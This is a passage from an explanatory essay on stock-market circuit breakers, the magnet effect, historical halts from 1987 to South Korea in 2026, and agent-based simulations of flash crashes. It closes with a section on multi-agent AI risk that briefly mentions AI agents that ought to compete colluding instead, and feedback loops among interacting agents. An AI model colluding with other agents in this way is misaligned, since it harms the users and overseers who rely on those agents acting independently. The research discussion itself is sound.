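When a share reaches its overnight band, trading doesn't pause automatically, but the exchange that lists the share can halt it, for example if traders keep placing orders outside the band. The halt lasts until the overnight session ends. This avoids reopening the share when few buyers are awake, but it could leave an investor unable to sell for several hours.

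Nasdaq and NYSE Arca generally accept only limit orders at night, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). This should prevent stop-loss orders from selling at almost any price, as they did in 2010.

The SEC's order does not add an overnight halt for the whole market. The 7% and 13% halts apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., so if many shares fell at night, separate price bands on thousands of individual shares would limit the fall. There are no bands from 4:00 a.m. until the regular session opens at 9:30, because the exchanges wanted prices to adjust freely to companies' morning announcements. The exchanges plan to study the overnight session and then propose permanent protections.

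## Whether trading halts stop a feedback loop

At 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price stopped falling. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, was meant for stop orders, which can trigger one another when the order book is thin. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it paused trading when such a chain would have moved the E-mini's price more than six index points in either direction. That day, the next trade would have been 6.5 points lower.

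Six points was only about 0.6% of the price. Stop Logic therefore responded to a gap in the order book, whereas the market-wide halts depended on how far prices had fallen that day.

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. Buyers could therefore add bids to an almost empty order book without sellers immediately trading against them. The exchange then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it used at the start of each day. A patent application for a similar safeguard, published on USPTO.report, describes a pause that lasts until the likely opening price is back within a set range, so the pause would continue until enough buyers had appeared.

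### What the 2010 rebound can show

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause had ultimately led to the rally that afternoon. A slide from a joint meeting of the SEC and CFTC also showed the rebound starting at the pause. In testimony, CME Group added that futures and share prices had moved almost together until the pause. Afterwards the E-mini stopped falling, while the share market, which had no such safeguard, continued to fall.

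Comparing futures with individual shares is useful because both markets faced the same news. But by then many firms that traded individual shares had paused their trading programs, so shares would probably have kept falling for a while even if futures had recovered without a pause.

The timing is also weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery than it looks. Stop Logic paused trading only when the next buyer's price was unusually far below the last trade, which is likely to happen near the bottom of a fall anyway. If the exchange had let the next trade go through at 1,049.50, buyers attracted by the low price might have started the recovery from there. Low prices were attracting buyers by then, since long-term investors bought enough during the recovery to absorb the rest of the sell program.

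The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash plausibly helped, because five seconds was a long time for the fast traders who had been passing contracts back and forth. But we can't tell from one case how much further prices would have fallen without it.

### The magnet effect

The main objection to trading halts is that they can speed up the fall they are meant to stop. Investors who expect a halt may sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be pulled toward the level that triggers the halt.

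Suppose an investor has to sell 10,000 shares today. Selling them slowly would cost $2,000 in lower prices, and selling them all immediately would cost $6,000. If a halt comes first, the delay will cost $20,000. With a probability p of a halt, waiting costs on average

20,000p + 2,000(1 − p)

which is more than $6,000 once p is above about 22%. If many investors reach that point together, their sales make a halt more likely, and investors who would have waited until p was 30% now sell too. In terms of the loop gain, h rises near the threshold even though nobody's selling formula has changed. Some buyers may also wait for the reopening, which would raise k.

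Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled traders who can choose when to trade. The prospect of a halt makes them trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make price movements larger. He then considered a halt that stops trading in two linked markets, a main market and a less liquid one. Some traders move to the less liquid market, where prices become more variable and liquidity improves, while price variability and liquidity both fall in the main market. Calmer prices in the main market could therefore wrongly suggest that a halt rule works.

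Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. Investors in their model disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more. Normally the optimists can reduce their debts by selling as prices fall, but they can't sell during a halt, so they sell before it. The price then falls to what more pessimistic investors are willing to pay.

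In the model, as the market approaches the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading increases and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in which investors trade to share risk, also predicts lower share prices. According to the 2023 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can make investors better off overall if much of their trading is irrational speculation.

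Both models deal mainly with what happens before a halt and less with the benefits after it, such as the auction that lets cautious buyers bid without worrying about the price they will get. They are therefore good evidence that the magnet effect could exist, but they can't show whether it outweighs those benefits.

Triggering halts on volatility instead of the price level might weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that the effect still occurs in its model with a volatility trigger, but is weaker. Traders can see how far the price is from a fixed threshold, but a volatility rule gives them a less obvious level to sell ahead of.

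### Looking for the magnet effect in real prices

High volatility near a threshold doesn't prove a magnet effect, because a market that has fallen 6% is usually volatile whether or not trading will stop at 7%. A convincing test has to compare similar falls with and without a threshold nearby, but market-wide halts are too rare to allow many such comparisons. Chen and colleagues report that their empirical analysis supports the model's predictions, but the shortage of comparisons makes it hard to say how much of the extra volatility the threshold caused.

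Daily price limits on individual shares provide many more cases, and the magnet effect is far from universal in them. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), a study of Chinese shares, reports that research on other markets has reached no consensus. It cites one study that found the effect in South Korea and another that found that US Treasury bond futures prices tended to reverse near the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites research on the Tehran exchange in which institutions contributed more to the effect than other investors did, which is evidence against the idea that the effect is mainly a panic among amateurs.

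But a price limit on one share is an imperfect guide to a market-wide halt. An investor who can't sell one company's shares can often sell another's, or an index future, which is impossible when all trading stops.

### US halts from 1997 to 2020

The Dow's fall on 27 October 1997 looks at first like a magnet effect. The index took just over five hours to fall the 350 points that triggered the first halt. After trading resumed, it fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, triggering the second halt. This was more than seven times the earlier average pace.

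Investors may have rushed to sell before that second halt. They may also have been sending orders prepared during the first one, or reacting to the same worries about Asian economies that had started the fall. The Dow regained 337 points the next day, which suggests that much of the fall was temporary. But the rebound doesn't show whether the halts deepened the fall or whether the overnight break helped end it.

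On 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fell about 5% in early trading, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Exchanges instead paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times under the limit-up/limit-down rules. Exchange-traded funds were affected most, as they had been in 2010. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, although the index had fallen far less.

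The pauses made these funds harder to value. Suppose trading has paused in a fifth of a fund's holdings, which could reopen within 10% of their last prices. The fund's value is then uncertain by 2% either way. A market maker who normally earns a few hundredths of a per cent on each trade has to quote much worse prices or stop quoting. If the fund then pauses too, arbitrageurs can't bring its price back into line with its holdings until it reopens. Pauses that make sense for individual shares can therefore cause fund prices to diverge from the value of the shares they hold.

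The market-wide halts did not operate again until March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time:

| Day in March 2020 | Fall at the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed lower than when trading stopped, but it never reached the second threshold of 13%. The first three halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to develop in share trading, and bad news had already arrived overnight.

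When the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make the halts permanent, it cited an industry working group that had judged that they calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges helped run that review of their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. Hui Chen, who co-wrote "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", was more doubtful, asking in an MIT Sloan article whether it had been necessary to pause the market so often "when it was going through a major fundamental shock".

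### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in its main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon. On 7 January it reached both again, and the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

On both days, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming. This is the best-known example of an apparent magnet effect. Investors who had just been unable to sell for 15 minutes had an unusually strong reason to sell quickly, because they knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

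Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, examined price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days, and how the effects spread between classes of Chinese shares. They judged the halts unfavourably. The experiment is good evidence against that particular design, but it can't separate the effect of setting the two thresholds close together from the effects of that week's bad economic news and falling currency.

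### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently provided many more cases. Its exchange stops all trading for 20 minutes if the main share index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8% below its previous close for one minute. There are further thresholds at 15% and 20%. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counts only six uses of this halt on the KOSPI before 2026.

By early November it had used the halt ten or eleven more times. The news agency Yonhap, whose reports ran in The Korea Times (*Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026) and other papers, counted ten. But two reports in The Korea Times show that Yonhap had called both the 13 July halt and the 28 July halt the year's seventh, so eleven is probably correct.

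On some of these days prices fell much further after trading resumed, and on others they partly recovered:

| Day in 2026 | Fall when trading stopped | Fall at the close | Reported reason for selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | At least 8% | 12.1% | War between the US and Iran |
| 28 July | Over 8% | 10.8% | Doubts about technology companies' AI spending |
| 15 October | Over 8% | 7.6% | The same doubts, and high US inflation |
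| 6 November | Over 8% | 6.0% | Fear of US limits on AI data centres |

The figures for March come from Asia Today (아시아투데이), and the July close comes from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*. October's figures come from UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), and November's come from the Newspim reporter Lee (이). These four days are weak evidence for either side. Prices could fall further even after a halt that worked perfectly if investors learned more bad news, and they might have recovered on 6 November without a halt.

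Park Sung-kyu (박성규) argued in *'검은 수요일'이 남긴 과제*, a newspaper column on the March crash, that the huge volume of sell orders just before the halt demonstrated the magnet effect. But heavy selling can push an index down 8% without a magnet effect, so the sell orders alone don't demonstrate one.

The exchange also has a milder curb, called a sidecar. If KOSPI 200 futures move 5% from the previous close and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in that direction for five minutes. People can still enter ordinary orders, and futures keep trading. The sidecar is meant to stop index arbitrage from carrying a fall in futures into shares, much like the "collar" the New York exchange adopted after 1987.

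Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi rally broken up by concerns about AI overvaluation, U.S. shutdown* (2025) reported that the exchange used this curb against program selling on 7 April and 5 November 2025. By 24 November 2026 the exchange had imposed the curb 101 times that year across its two share markets, according to the columnist Hong (홍) in *벌써 101번째 사이드카*. Many of the 2026 curbs stopped program buying when prices rose.

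Sidecars have often failed to prevent a full halt. On 28 and 29 July the exchange suspended program selling early in the day, but prices kept falling until it had to stop all trading, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026). Program selling may still have made those falls worse, since the suspension lasts only five minutes. But people could keep selling during the suspension, and critics told the newspaper that delayed orders can flood in when programs resume.

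The Korea Capital Market Institute found that some program trades, including hedging trades, reduce volatility during the day, according to Segye Ilbo (세계일보). A ban on all program trades therefore removes buyers or sellers who might have helped steady prices. The institute suggested exempting these trades, or imposing the curb only when program trades are pushing prices further in the direction they are already moving.

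On 6 November the exchange imposed a sidecar shortly after a full halt ended. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the time as 9:34 a.m. The rule compares futures with the previous day's close, so a sidecar can start while prices are recovering if they are still at least 5% down. Its timing therefore does not necessarily mean that selling had resumed.

### Thresholds, timing and reopening

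The main halts differed in how soon a further fall could stop trading again:

| Halt | First threshold | Next threshold | Length of first halt | Was the next threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | About 4.5% | About 7.1% | 30 minutes | Yes, after 24 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 15 minutes | Yes, within minutes, on both days |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 15 minutes | No, on any of four days |
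| South Korea, the four days above | 8% | 15% | 20 minutes | No |

This pattern fits the magnet effect, because investors have less reason to rush to trade when the next halt is far away. But chance could also explain it, because prices moving at random would typically take about nine times as long to reach a threshold three times as far away. It is safer to conclude that a second threshold close to the first is a bad idea, because under either explanation a market that is already volatile will probably soon halt again.

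A longer halt is not always better. The E-mini halt only had to last long enough for programs to refill the order book. Investors need much longer to decide whether a war or a pandemic has changed the value of companies, and a 15-minute halt may give them time to become more worried without learning much.

How the market reopens also matters. Stop Logic let traders add bids throughout the pause. In South Korea, according to UA.News, traders could only cancel orders during the first 20 minutes, and then had a ten-minute auction. Buyers therefore could not show interest until the auction, but they had more time to think before bidding.

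Halts also need to cover linked markets. On 6 November the Korean exchange stopped both shares and futures, as New York and Chicago now do. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a safeguard, added later, that also pauses the options linked to a paused future. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the future resumes, so option traders can see the future's price before they quote.

Links between countries are harder to control. US funds that hold Korean shares can trade while trading in Seoul is halted, and the new overnight session in New York will overlap with much of the Korean trading day. The funds' prices could then affect what Korean investors expect when the halt ends.

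Pausing single shares can also distort an index dominated by a few very large companies. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up about 46% of the KOSPI in early November. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics, both moved into separate auctions at the opening on 6 November, and the index at first fell only 2–3%. It plunged when the two shares returned to normal trading. Part of that plunge would have been an earlier fall showing up late in the index, as happened with the shares that opened late on 19 October 1987.

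A halt may not be necessary to stop some falls. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated traders with stop-loss orders and found that limiting the price worked about as well as halting trade, if both rules used the same price range and time period. But the simulated falls came from mistaken orders in a single share, so the result is more relevant to a one-cent trade in Accenture than to a worldwide sell-off.

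### Trading loops and responses to news

A halt can do much more about a feedback loop than about bad news. Consider two falls of 10% in the simple model, where the total fall is the initial shock divided by 1 minus the loop gain:

| Initial shock from news | Loop gain | Total fall | Total fall if the gain had been half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 6% | 0.4 | 10% | 7.5% |

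An exchange can't tell from a 10% fall alone which row of the table applies. In *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*, Im (2026) similarly criticized the sidecar because its trigger doesn't distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade.

The speed of the recovery gives some evidence afterwards of whether a feedback loop or news caused the fall. In 2010, the E-mini regained most of its loss within about 20 minutes of the pause, with no good news to explain it. We would expect this if the pause interrupted a trading loop, or if the loop had ended by itself. In March 2020, by contrast, prices mostly fell further after the halts while news about the pandemic got worse. Those halts probably delayed some of the response to the news, although they may also have made trading more orderly.

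*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a price fall to a bank run when people sell because they expect others to sell. A halt is most promising in that situation because it stops everyone at once and gives buyers time to arrive. But it can also start a run if it frightens people who weren't going to sell.

Theoretical research is more critical of halts than regulators usually are. A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that in most models, any interruption is worse than free trading because it keeps information out of prices. The exceptions are models in which limits help investors share risk. Evidence from actual halts is too mixed to support either a strong defence or a ban. It best supports brief pauses when the order book is nearly empty, and gives the least support to closely spaced thresholds that can shut the market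 for a day. For the market-wide halts now used in the US, which have widely spaced thresholds, there is little evidence of serious harm and no convincing estimate of how much they help.

Regulators can also act on the forced selling. In South Korea, investors who borrow to buy shares normally have to keep shares worth at least 140% of the loan. Suppose an investor owes 10 million won and holds shares worth 16 million. A 15% fall cuts the shares to 13.6 million, which is 400,000 won below the required 14 million. If the investor doesn't add money, the broker has to sell 1 million won of shares and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan. Like portfolio insurance, this rule requires sales because prices have fallen.

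After the halt of 6 November, the Korean regulator suspended the 140% requirement until January to slow these sales, according to Segye Ilbo's (세계일보) *‘반도체 투톱 쏠림’ 한계 드러낸 韓증시*. The suspension lowers h, which a halt does not change, but brokers could lose more if prices keep falling and borrowers can't repay. On the afternoon of 23 November, the KOSPI was almost 7% below its 6 November close, according to International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt*. Foreign investors were still selling heavily, and the requirement did not drive their sales.

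## What the crashes show about interacting automated agents

People cite the two crashes as evidence that a system of automated agents can fail badly even though none of the agents is trying to make it fail. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each trader or program followed a limited rule, which took little account of what the rule would do to the market as a whole.
2. None of them aimed at a market collapse.
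3. The interaction between their rules caused much of the damage.
4. Therefore a system can fail without any agent in it seeking the failure.

One good example is enough to show that interacting automated agents can cause this kind of failure. Someone who blames the 1987 crash mostly on bad news can still accept that conclusion because of the 2010 flash crash. But showing that such failures can happen doesn't establish how often they happen or how bad they can get.

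### Limited rules and faulty rules

Many of the rules were clearly limited. The portfolio insurers' formula treated the share price as given, the 2010 sell program responded only to trading volume, and the pauses that trading firms built into their programs protected only those firms. But the mutual fund investors who withdrew their money in October 1987, and the hedge funds that sold ahead of the insurers, were using their own judgement. The 1987 crash therefore shows fixed rules interacting with human decisions, and only partly shows automated agents interacting with each other.

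The 2010 sell program is a problem for the stronger claim that every rule was reasonable on its own. *Recreating the Algorithm That Almost Broke Wall Street* argues that the flash crash "would very likely have been avoided" without a selling rule based on volume alone. On this view, the 2010 crash was mainly caused by one badly designed program, and better checks on each program would prevent the next crash.

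The objection is right that the program was badly designed, but the crash could have depended on both the program and the other traders' limits. It might not have happened without the program, or if fast traders had been willing to hold 35,000 contracts for half an hour. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics*, add that traders had used this way of selling before "with no known negative impact", so the program might have done little harm in a calmer market.

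The objection also doesn't apply to the other examples. A firm that stops trading when its price data look wrong is acting sensibly, and the harm in individual shares came from many firms doing so at once. Portfolio insurers assumed that their sales wouldn't move prices, which was accurate enough for any single fund.

So it is false that every rule was reasonable, but the argument only needs the rules to be limited, and most of them were.

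### Aims and damage

The second premise is well supported. Even the traders who may have hoped to profit from portfolio insurers' forced sales in 1987, and Navinder Sarao in 2010, wanted something much smaller than a collapse.

It is harder to establish how much of the damage came from interaction. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, the size of the main sales explains about half of the 1987 fall and one eighth of the 2010 fall. Other traders' responses are the most likely explanation for the rest of the 2010 fall, but subtracting one estimate from the total gives only the unexplained portion and doesn't measure the interaction.

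Researchers can rerun a simulated market thousands of times and change one factor at a time, but they cannot rerun 6 May 2010 without the sell program.

### Investors who buy falls and investors who sell them

The simplest simulated markets have two types of investor. Rebalancers keep a fixed proportion of their wealth in shares, so they buy after prices fall, while portfolio insurers sell. Kim and Markowitz simulated such a market in 1989 to study how portfolio insurance might destabilise prices.

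The mix of strategies matters because rebalancers buy when prices fall while portfolio insurers sell, and the amounts can differ greatly. Suppose every investor has $100. A rebalancer who keeps half in shares holds $50 of shares and $50 of cash. If shares fall 10%, the rebalancer has $45 of shares and $95 in total, and buys $2.50 of shares to bring the holding back to half, or $47.50. An insurer with a floor of $80 and a multiplier of 4, as in the earlier example of constant-proportion insurance, sells $24 of shares after the same fall.

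| Insurers among 100 investors | Insurers sell | Rebalancers buy | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $120 | $237.50 | $117.50 of buying |
| 10 | $240 | $225 | $15 of selling |
| 25 | $600 | $187.50 | $412.50 of selling |

The investors' combined response steadies the price with five insurers but starts to push it down further with ten. Looking at any one investor's rule wouldn't reveal this, because the rules are the same in every row. The calculation covers only the first round of trading and leaves out everyone who buys because shares look cheap, so the tipping point of about 9% applies only to this example.

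### A simulated E-mini market

Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, built a simulated version of the futures market where the 2010 fall began. They used the same categories of trader as Kirilenko and colleagues. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012), in *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future*, list the settings:

| Type of trader | Typical time between orders | Largest position, in contracts | Share of trading |
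|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% |
| Market maker | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% |
| Opportunistic | 2 minutes | 120 | 33% |
| Fundamental buyer | 1 minute | No limit | 9% |
| Fundamental seller | 1 minute | No limit | 9% |
| Small | 2 hours | 30 | 1% |

Each simulated trader draws the size and price of its next order at random from distributions that match real orders, without planning ahead or estimating what the contracts are worth. Economists call this a zero-intelligence model. Its advantage is that nobody can attribute the results to a clever strategy the researchers chose.

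Two simple rules make some traders more likely to buy or to sell, and Paddrik and colleagues give the formulas in their 2014 study. Once a trader's position passes half its limit, it becomes more likely to trade back towards zero. A market maker that has bought 90 contracts, with a limit of 120, makes its next order a purchase with probability 1 − 90/120, or 25%. High-frequency traders follow the balance of the order book:

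probability of buying = contracts bid for at the best price / (contracts bid for + contracts offered at the best prices)

If buyers want 100 contracts and sellers offer 300, the next high-frequency order has a 25% chance of being a purchase and a 75% chance of being a sale. This rule makes fast traders more likely to sell when sell orders already exceed buy orders.

The researchers then added a program that sold a fixed percentage of the previous minute's volume, and ran the simulation 2,000 times. They varied the percentage from 0 to 9 and kept the other traders and the market's rules the same. The chance of a flash crash rose steeply above about 4%, and the program on 6 May had used 9%.

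This is good evidence that a volume-based seller can destabilise an otherwise working market of simple traders. It is weaker evidence that feedback was the cause, because a program that takes a larger share of volume also sells faster. A cleaner test would compare it with a program that sold the same number of contracts on a fixed timetable. The model also builds in part of the crash by assuming that automated traders start to retreat when the price is 24 ticks (six points) below its recent average, and that fundamental traders withdraw when it is 70 ticks from the price at the start of the day. Outsiders can't fully check the model because the real order data behind it are confidential.

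In a different experiment with the 2012 version of the model, Hayes and colleagues made every new order stay in the order book for a minimum time, which they varied from zero to 1.25 seconds. Only high-frequency traders routinely cancelled orders that fast, so the rule slowed them and hardly affected anyone else. As the minimum time rose, prices became less volatile over most of the range, and orders took longer to fill. The gap between the best bid and offer barely changed.

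The experiment shows that the speed of one group can affect price swings even when the news and everybody's orders follow the same patterns. However, it didn't involve a crash, and real firms would have changed their strategies in response to such a rule. To save computing time, Hayes and colleagues shrank the market to 1/32 of its real size, which left the equivalent of half a high-frequency firm. They represented that half-firm with slower traders, so the experiment provides little evidence about 16 fast firms passing contracts among themselves.

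### Two market makers who cannot stop trading

Clack and colleagues simulated a much smaller market and followed every message in it. Its market makers are designed to stay below a limit on their holdings. For example, one with a limit of 100 contracts always bids for 99 minus its current holding. If it holds 40, it bids for 59, so it ends up with 99 even if somebody fills the whole bid. Clack and colleagues prove algebraically that, under normal conditions, such a trader never reaches its limit.

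The proof assumes that the trading program has an accurate record of its holdings. Suppose that confirmations of its trades arrive late. The program bids for 59 contracts and a seller fills the order, but the program's record still shows 40, so it bids for 59 again. If someone fills that bid too, it holds 158. When the confirmations arrive, the program enters what Clack and colleagues call a panic phase, in which it stops quoting and sells 100 contracts at whatever price it can get.

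If the buyer is a second market maker with the same problem, the two can get stuck. With limits of 100 and confirmations that arrive two time steps late, their recorded holdings go round in a cycle:

| Time step | First market maker | Second market maker | Who is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −98 | 198 | Second |
| 4 | 2 | 98 | Neither |
| 6 | 102 | −2 | First |
| 10 | 2 | 98 | Neither |
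| 12 | −98 | 198 | Second |

At step 12 the two programs are back where they started. The seller who set off the trouble has left, but the programs keep selling contracts to each other and losing money on the forced sales. Neither program adapts or tries to exploit the other, and each would be stable trading alone.

Clack and colleagues got similar swings from market makers with different limits and pricing rules, so the result doesn't depend on the programs being identical. In one run with five market makers, prices fell by about 40% in roughly a tenth of a second. In another, where the traders started with the opposite imbalance, prices rose by about 50%.

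The model probably exaggerates these price changes. To keep the mathematics simple, its exchange immediately cancels every unfilled order, so no depth can build up in the book. Its only traders are market makers. Clack and colleagues acknowledge that in a normal market, other traders' orders would outweigh the loop's effect. They expect the loop to matter when most other traders have left, as was roughly the case at 2:45 p.m. on 6 May.

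### Contagion through borrowed money

Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, asked how a crash in one asset could spread to others. They combined the simulated E-mini traders with 50 investment funds and 50 assets. Each fund had borrowed to buy about half the assets, chosen at random, and had no spare cash.

A bank watches each fund's leverage, the loan divided by the fund's own capital. If leverage rises too far above its starting level, the bank makes the fund sell assets. Suppose a fund has $1 million of capital and borrows $3 million, so its leverage is 3, and the bank lets that rise by 1%, to 3.03. If the fund's assets lose 0.25%, it loses $10,000, its capital drops to $990,000, and its leverage reaches 3.0303. To return to 3, it has to sell $30,000 of assets, three dollars for every dollar it lost.

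A fund that keeps its debt at three times its capital follows the same arithmetic as portfolio insurance. It always owns assets worth four times its capital, just as a constant-proportion insurer with a multiplier of 4 owns shares worth four times the gap between its portfolio and its floor. The loan terms make the fund's managers follow a rule similar to portfolio insurance, even if they have never heard of it.

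Paulin and colleagues started each run by forcing the price of one asset down. They varied the funds' leverage, their capital and the bank's tolerance, and counted how many funds lost all their capital. Depending on the settings, either almost no funds failed or almost all of them did, with only a narrow band of settings in between. In one set of runs, the market was typically stable when funds borrowed $1.50 for each dollar of capital, and typically unstable when they borrowed $3.

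In the series of runs with leverage of 3, crashes almost stopped spreading once the bank allowed more than 3% of slack. By the formula above, 3% of slack lets assets fall by only about 0.7% before a fund must sell, compared with 0.25% at 1% of slack.

The effect of spreading each fund's money over more assets depended on leverage. When leverage was low, it prevented cascades entirely once funds held at least three quarters of the assets, because no single asset could cause them large losses. At high leverage, it gave losses more ways to spread.

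In a model by Paulin and colleagues, crashes spread from asset to asset within minutes, so the researchers concluded that precautions would probably work better than intervening afterwards. The simulated funds couldn't add cash or choose what to sell first, and they never bought at low prices, so they spread distress more easily than more realistic funds would. But the model also leaves out index futures and index funds, which would give distress more ways to spread.

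### Reproducing a crash doesn't explain it

Two models can produce a price chart that looks like 6 May 2010 through different mechanisms. In the simulated E-mini market, a large seller uses up the bids and frightened traders withdraw. In Clack and colleagues' model, late messages cause market makers to lose track of what they hold. This model produces a similar chart when the researchers add other traders and estimate the figures they don't know. We therefore can't determine from the price chart alone which mechanism was at work that day.

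Small modelling choices also affect the fit. Paulin and colleagues point out that prices in the original E-mini model fell too gradually because every trader had to place orders within ten ticks of the current price. They let small traders place orders up to 1,000 ticks away, and the simulated crash became steeper and more realistic. The change may be sensible, but it shows that researchers who know how the real crash unfolded can adjust a model until it matches.

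A stronger test would check something the model didn't use as an input. For instance, Clack and colleagues' explanation implies that fast traders in the E-mini received late confirmations just before they began trading rapidly among themselves. As evidence of delays that day, they cite the New York Stock Exchange's share quotes, which reached a public data feed 5–24 seconds late. But those quotes came from a different market, and they were late prices rather than late records of a trader's own trades. Message logs from the exchange where the E-mini trades could show whether the confirmations were late.

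Even with this weakness, the simulations support part of the argument. They show that the proposed mechanisms can produce a crash in a model even when no agent has the goal of causing one and most have no goals at all. Without such a model, one could fairly suspect that "interaction" is only a name for the part of a crash nobody has explained.

### Why testing one program at a time can miss the fault

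Clack and colleagues' market maker would pass almost any test its owner ran on it alone. Its positions stay inside the limit, and the owner could even prove that they always will. The fault depends on conditions the owner doesn't control. It appears only when messages arrive late and there is a large seller, and it becomes self-sustaining only when there is a second market maker to trade with.

In a separate experiment with one asset, Paulin and colleagues varied the size of a distressed seller's orders, as a percentage of market volume, and how often it sent them. At each frequency, crashes almost never happened below a certain order size, and that size was larger when orders were less frequent. Two sellers who each send an order every 20 seconds are equivalent to one who sends an order every 10 seconds, so orders that are safe from either seller alone can cause a crash when both are selling,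 even if neither program has a bug.

A test that replays old prices has a similar limitation. If a program sells into a recording of last year's market, the recorded prices don't respond to its sales. The program may look harmless because the test leaves out the feedback loop that makes it dangerous.

The obvious remedy, testing programs together, is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. A market with 100 programs has 4,950 pairs. Testing each pair in ten market conditions would take 49,500 tests, and that leaves out groups of three or more. Firms also won't show each other their code. Clack and colleagues admit that they don't yet know how to find all the feedback loops in a very large model or compare the loops' strength.

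A more practical approach is to test each program against a few situations known to cause trouble, such as late confirmations, a nearly empty order book, or many copies of itself. Clack and colleagues suggest that traders could check for common forms of feedback, and that exchanges could make delays more predictable. Testing what the 2010 sell program would do if volume rose tenfold while prices fell might well have revealed the problem.

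Regulators can also watch the whole market instead of its parts. In a 2014 working paper published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Paddrik and colleagues compared several possible warning signs of a crash. The best ones used waiting orders as well as completed trades. One measured the gap between the average price buyers were bidding and the average price sellers wanted. Another left out orders from automated accounts, on the theory that those orders might vanish when someone tried to trade with them.

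According to Paddrik and colleagues, such measures could signal a likely crash about one minute ahead. That is long enough for an exchange's computers to react, but probably too short for a committee to make a decision. The researchers checked the measures against only two real crashes, in the E-mini in 2010 and in crude oil futures in 2012, which is far too few to know how often the warnings would be false. A false alarm could also do harm by frightening buyers away.

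### The wider claim about AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. They expect AI agents to interact increasingly often, in finance and military planning and later in areas such as power supply and transport. They complain that developers still build and test these systems "in isolation".

Hammond and colleagues divide the possible failures into three groups. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They list feedback loops separately, among the conditions that make such failures more likely. They describe these conditions as largely independent of the agents' exact goals, which is close to the conclusion drawn from the crashes.

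Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the flash crash is one of several works cited for the claim that errors "acceptable in isolation" could compound in a network of agents. The crash fits this claim, but "errors" is not quite the right word for what the fast traders did. They kept their positions small by selling excess contracts, as their owners had designed them to do. If anything, this makes the example more worrying, because removing each agent's errors wouldn't have removed the position limits that made them sell.

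Hammond and colleagues also argue that alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its owner or user wants, isn't enough to prevent conflict if the owners want different things. In 1987, every insured fund wanted to sell before prices fell further, and they couldn't all do so. A computer that carried out each fund's wishes more faithfully would have sold faster than the insurers did, and might have made the crash worse.

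Drawing conclusions about advanced AI from trading programs still requires a large leap. Hammond and colleagues themselves say that systems of many advanced agents are rare so far, or operate only under tight control. They call for simulations of how such agents behave together, and for studies of how well the simulations match reality. Those studies are important because different models can easily reproduce the same crash.

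### Agents that learn

Most of the rules described so far were fixed. The sell program could not slow down in response to terrible prices. An agent that learns might, so more capable traders would not necessarily repeat the same crash.

But learning can create loops as well as break them. An agent that trains mostly on ordinary days may learn to buy after a 1% fall without ever having seen a day when the other buyers disappear. Agents that train on the same data may also learn the same lesson. Hayes and colleagues describe a 2008 model by the economist Frank Westerhoff in which traders switch to whichever of two strategies has recently made more money. The switching leads to herding, and the simulated market has calm and volatile periods, as real markets do. In the model, trading halts limited the largest rises and falls.

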